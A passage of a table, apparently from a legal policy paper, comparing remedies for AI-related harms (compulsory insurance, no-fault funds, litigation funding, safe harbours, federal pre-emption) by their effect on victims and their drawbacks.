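| Compulsory insurance | Helps collect from small companies | Little | Some, if it covers pollution | Fewer small developers |
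| No-fault fund | Poor fit for chatbot deaths | Large help where records identify victims | Large help, as in Japan | Weak deterrence unless the levy follows the harm |
| Litigation funding | Rarely needed | Some, for large groups | Some | Can absorb most of a settlement |
| Cheaper legal work through AI | Some | Some, if the evidence is available | Some | More work for courts and both sides |
| Safe harbour for certified developers | Removes claims over misuse by customers | Little change under Ball's version | Little change | Some victims go unpaid |
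| Federal pre-emption | Harmful if it covers tort law | Could remove state rights to fixed sums | Clean Air Act suits survive | Victims depend on Congress to replace lost remedies |
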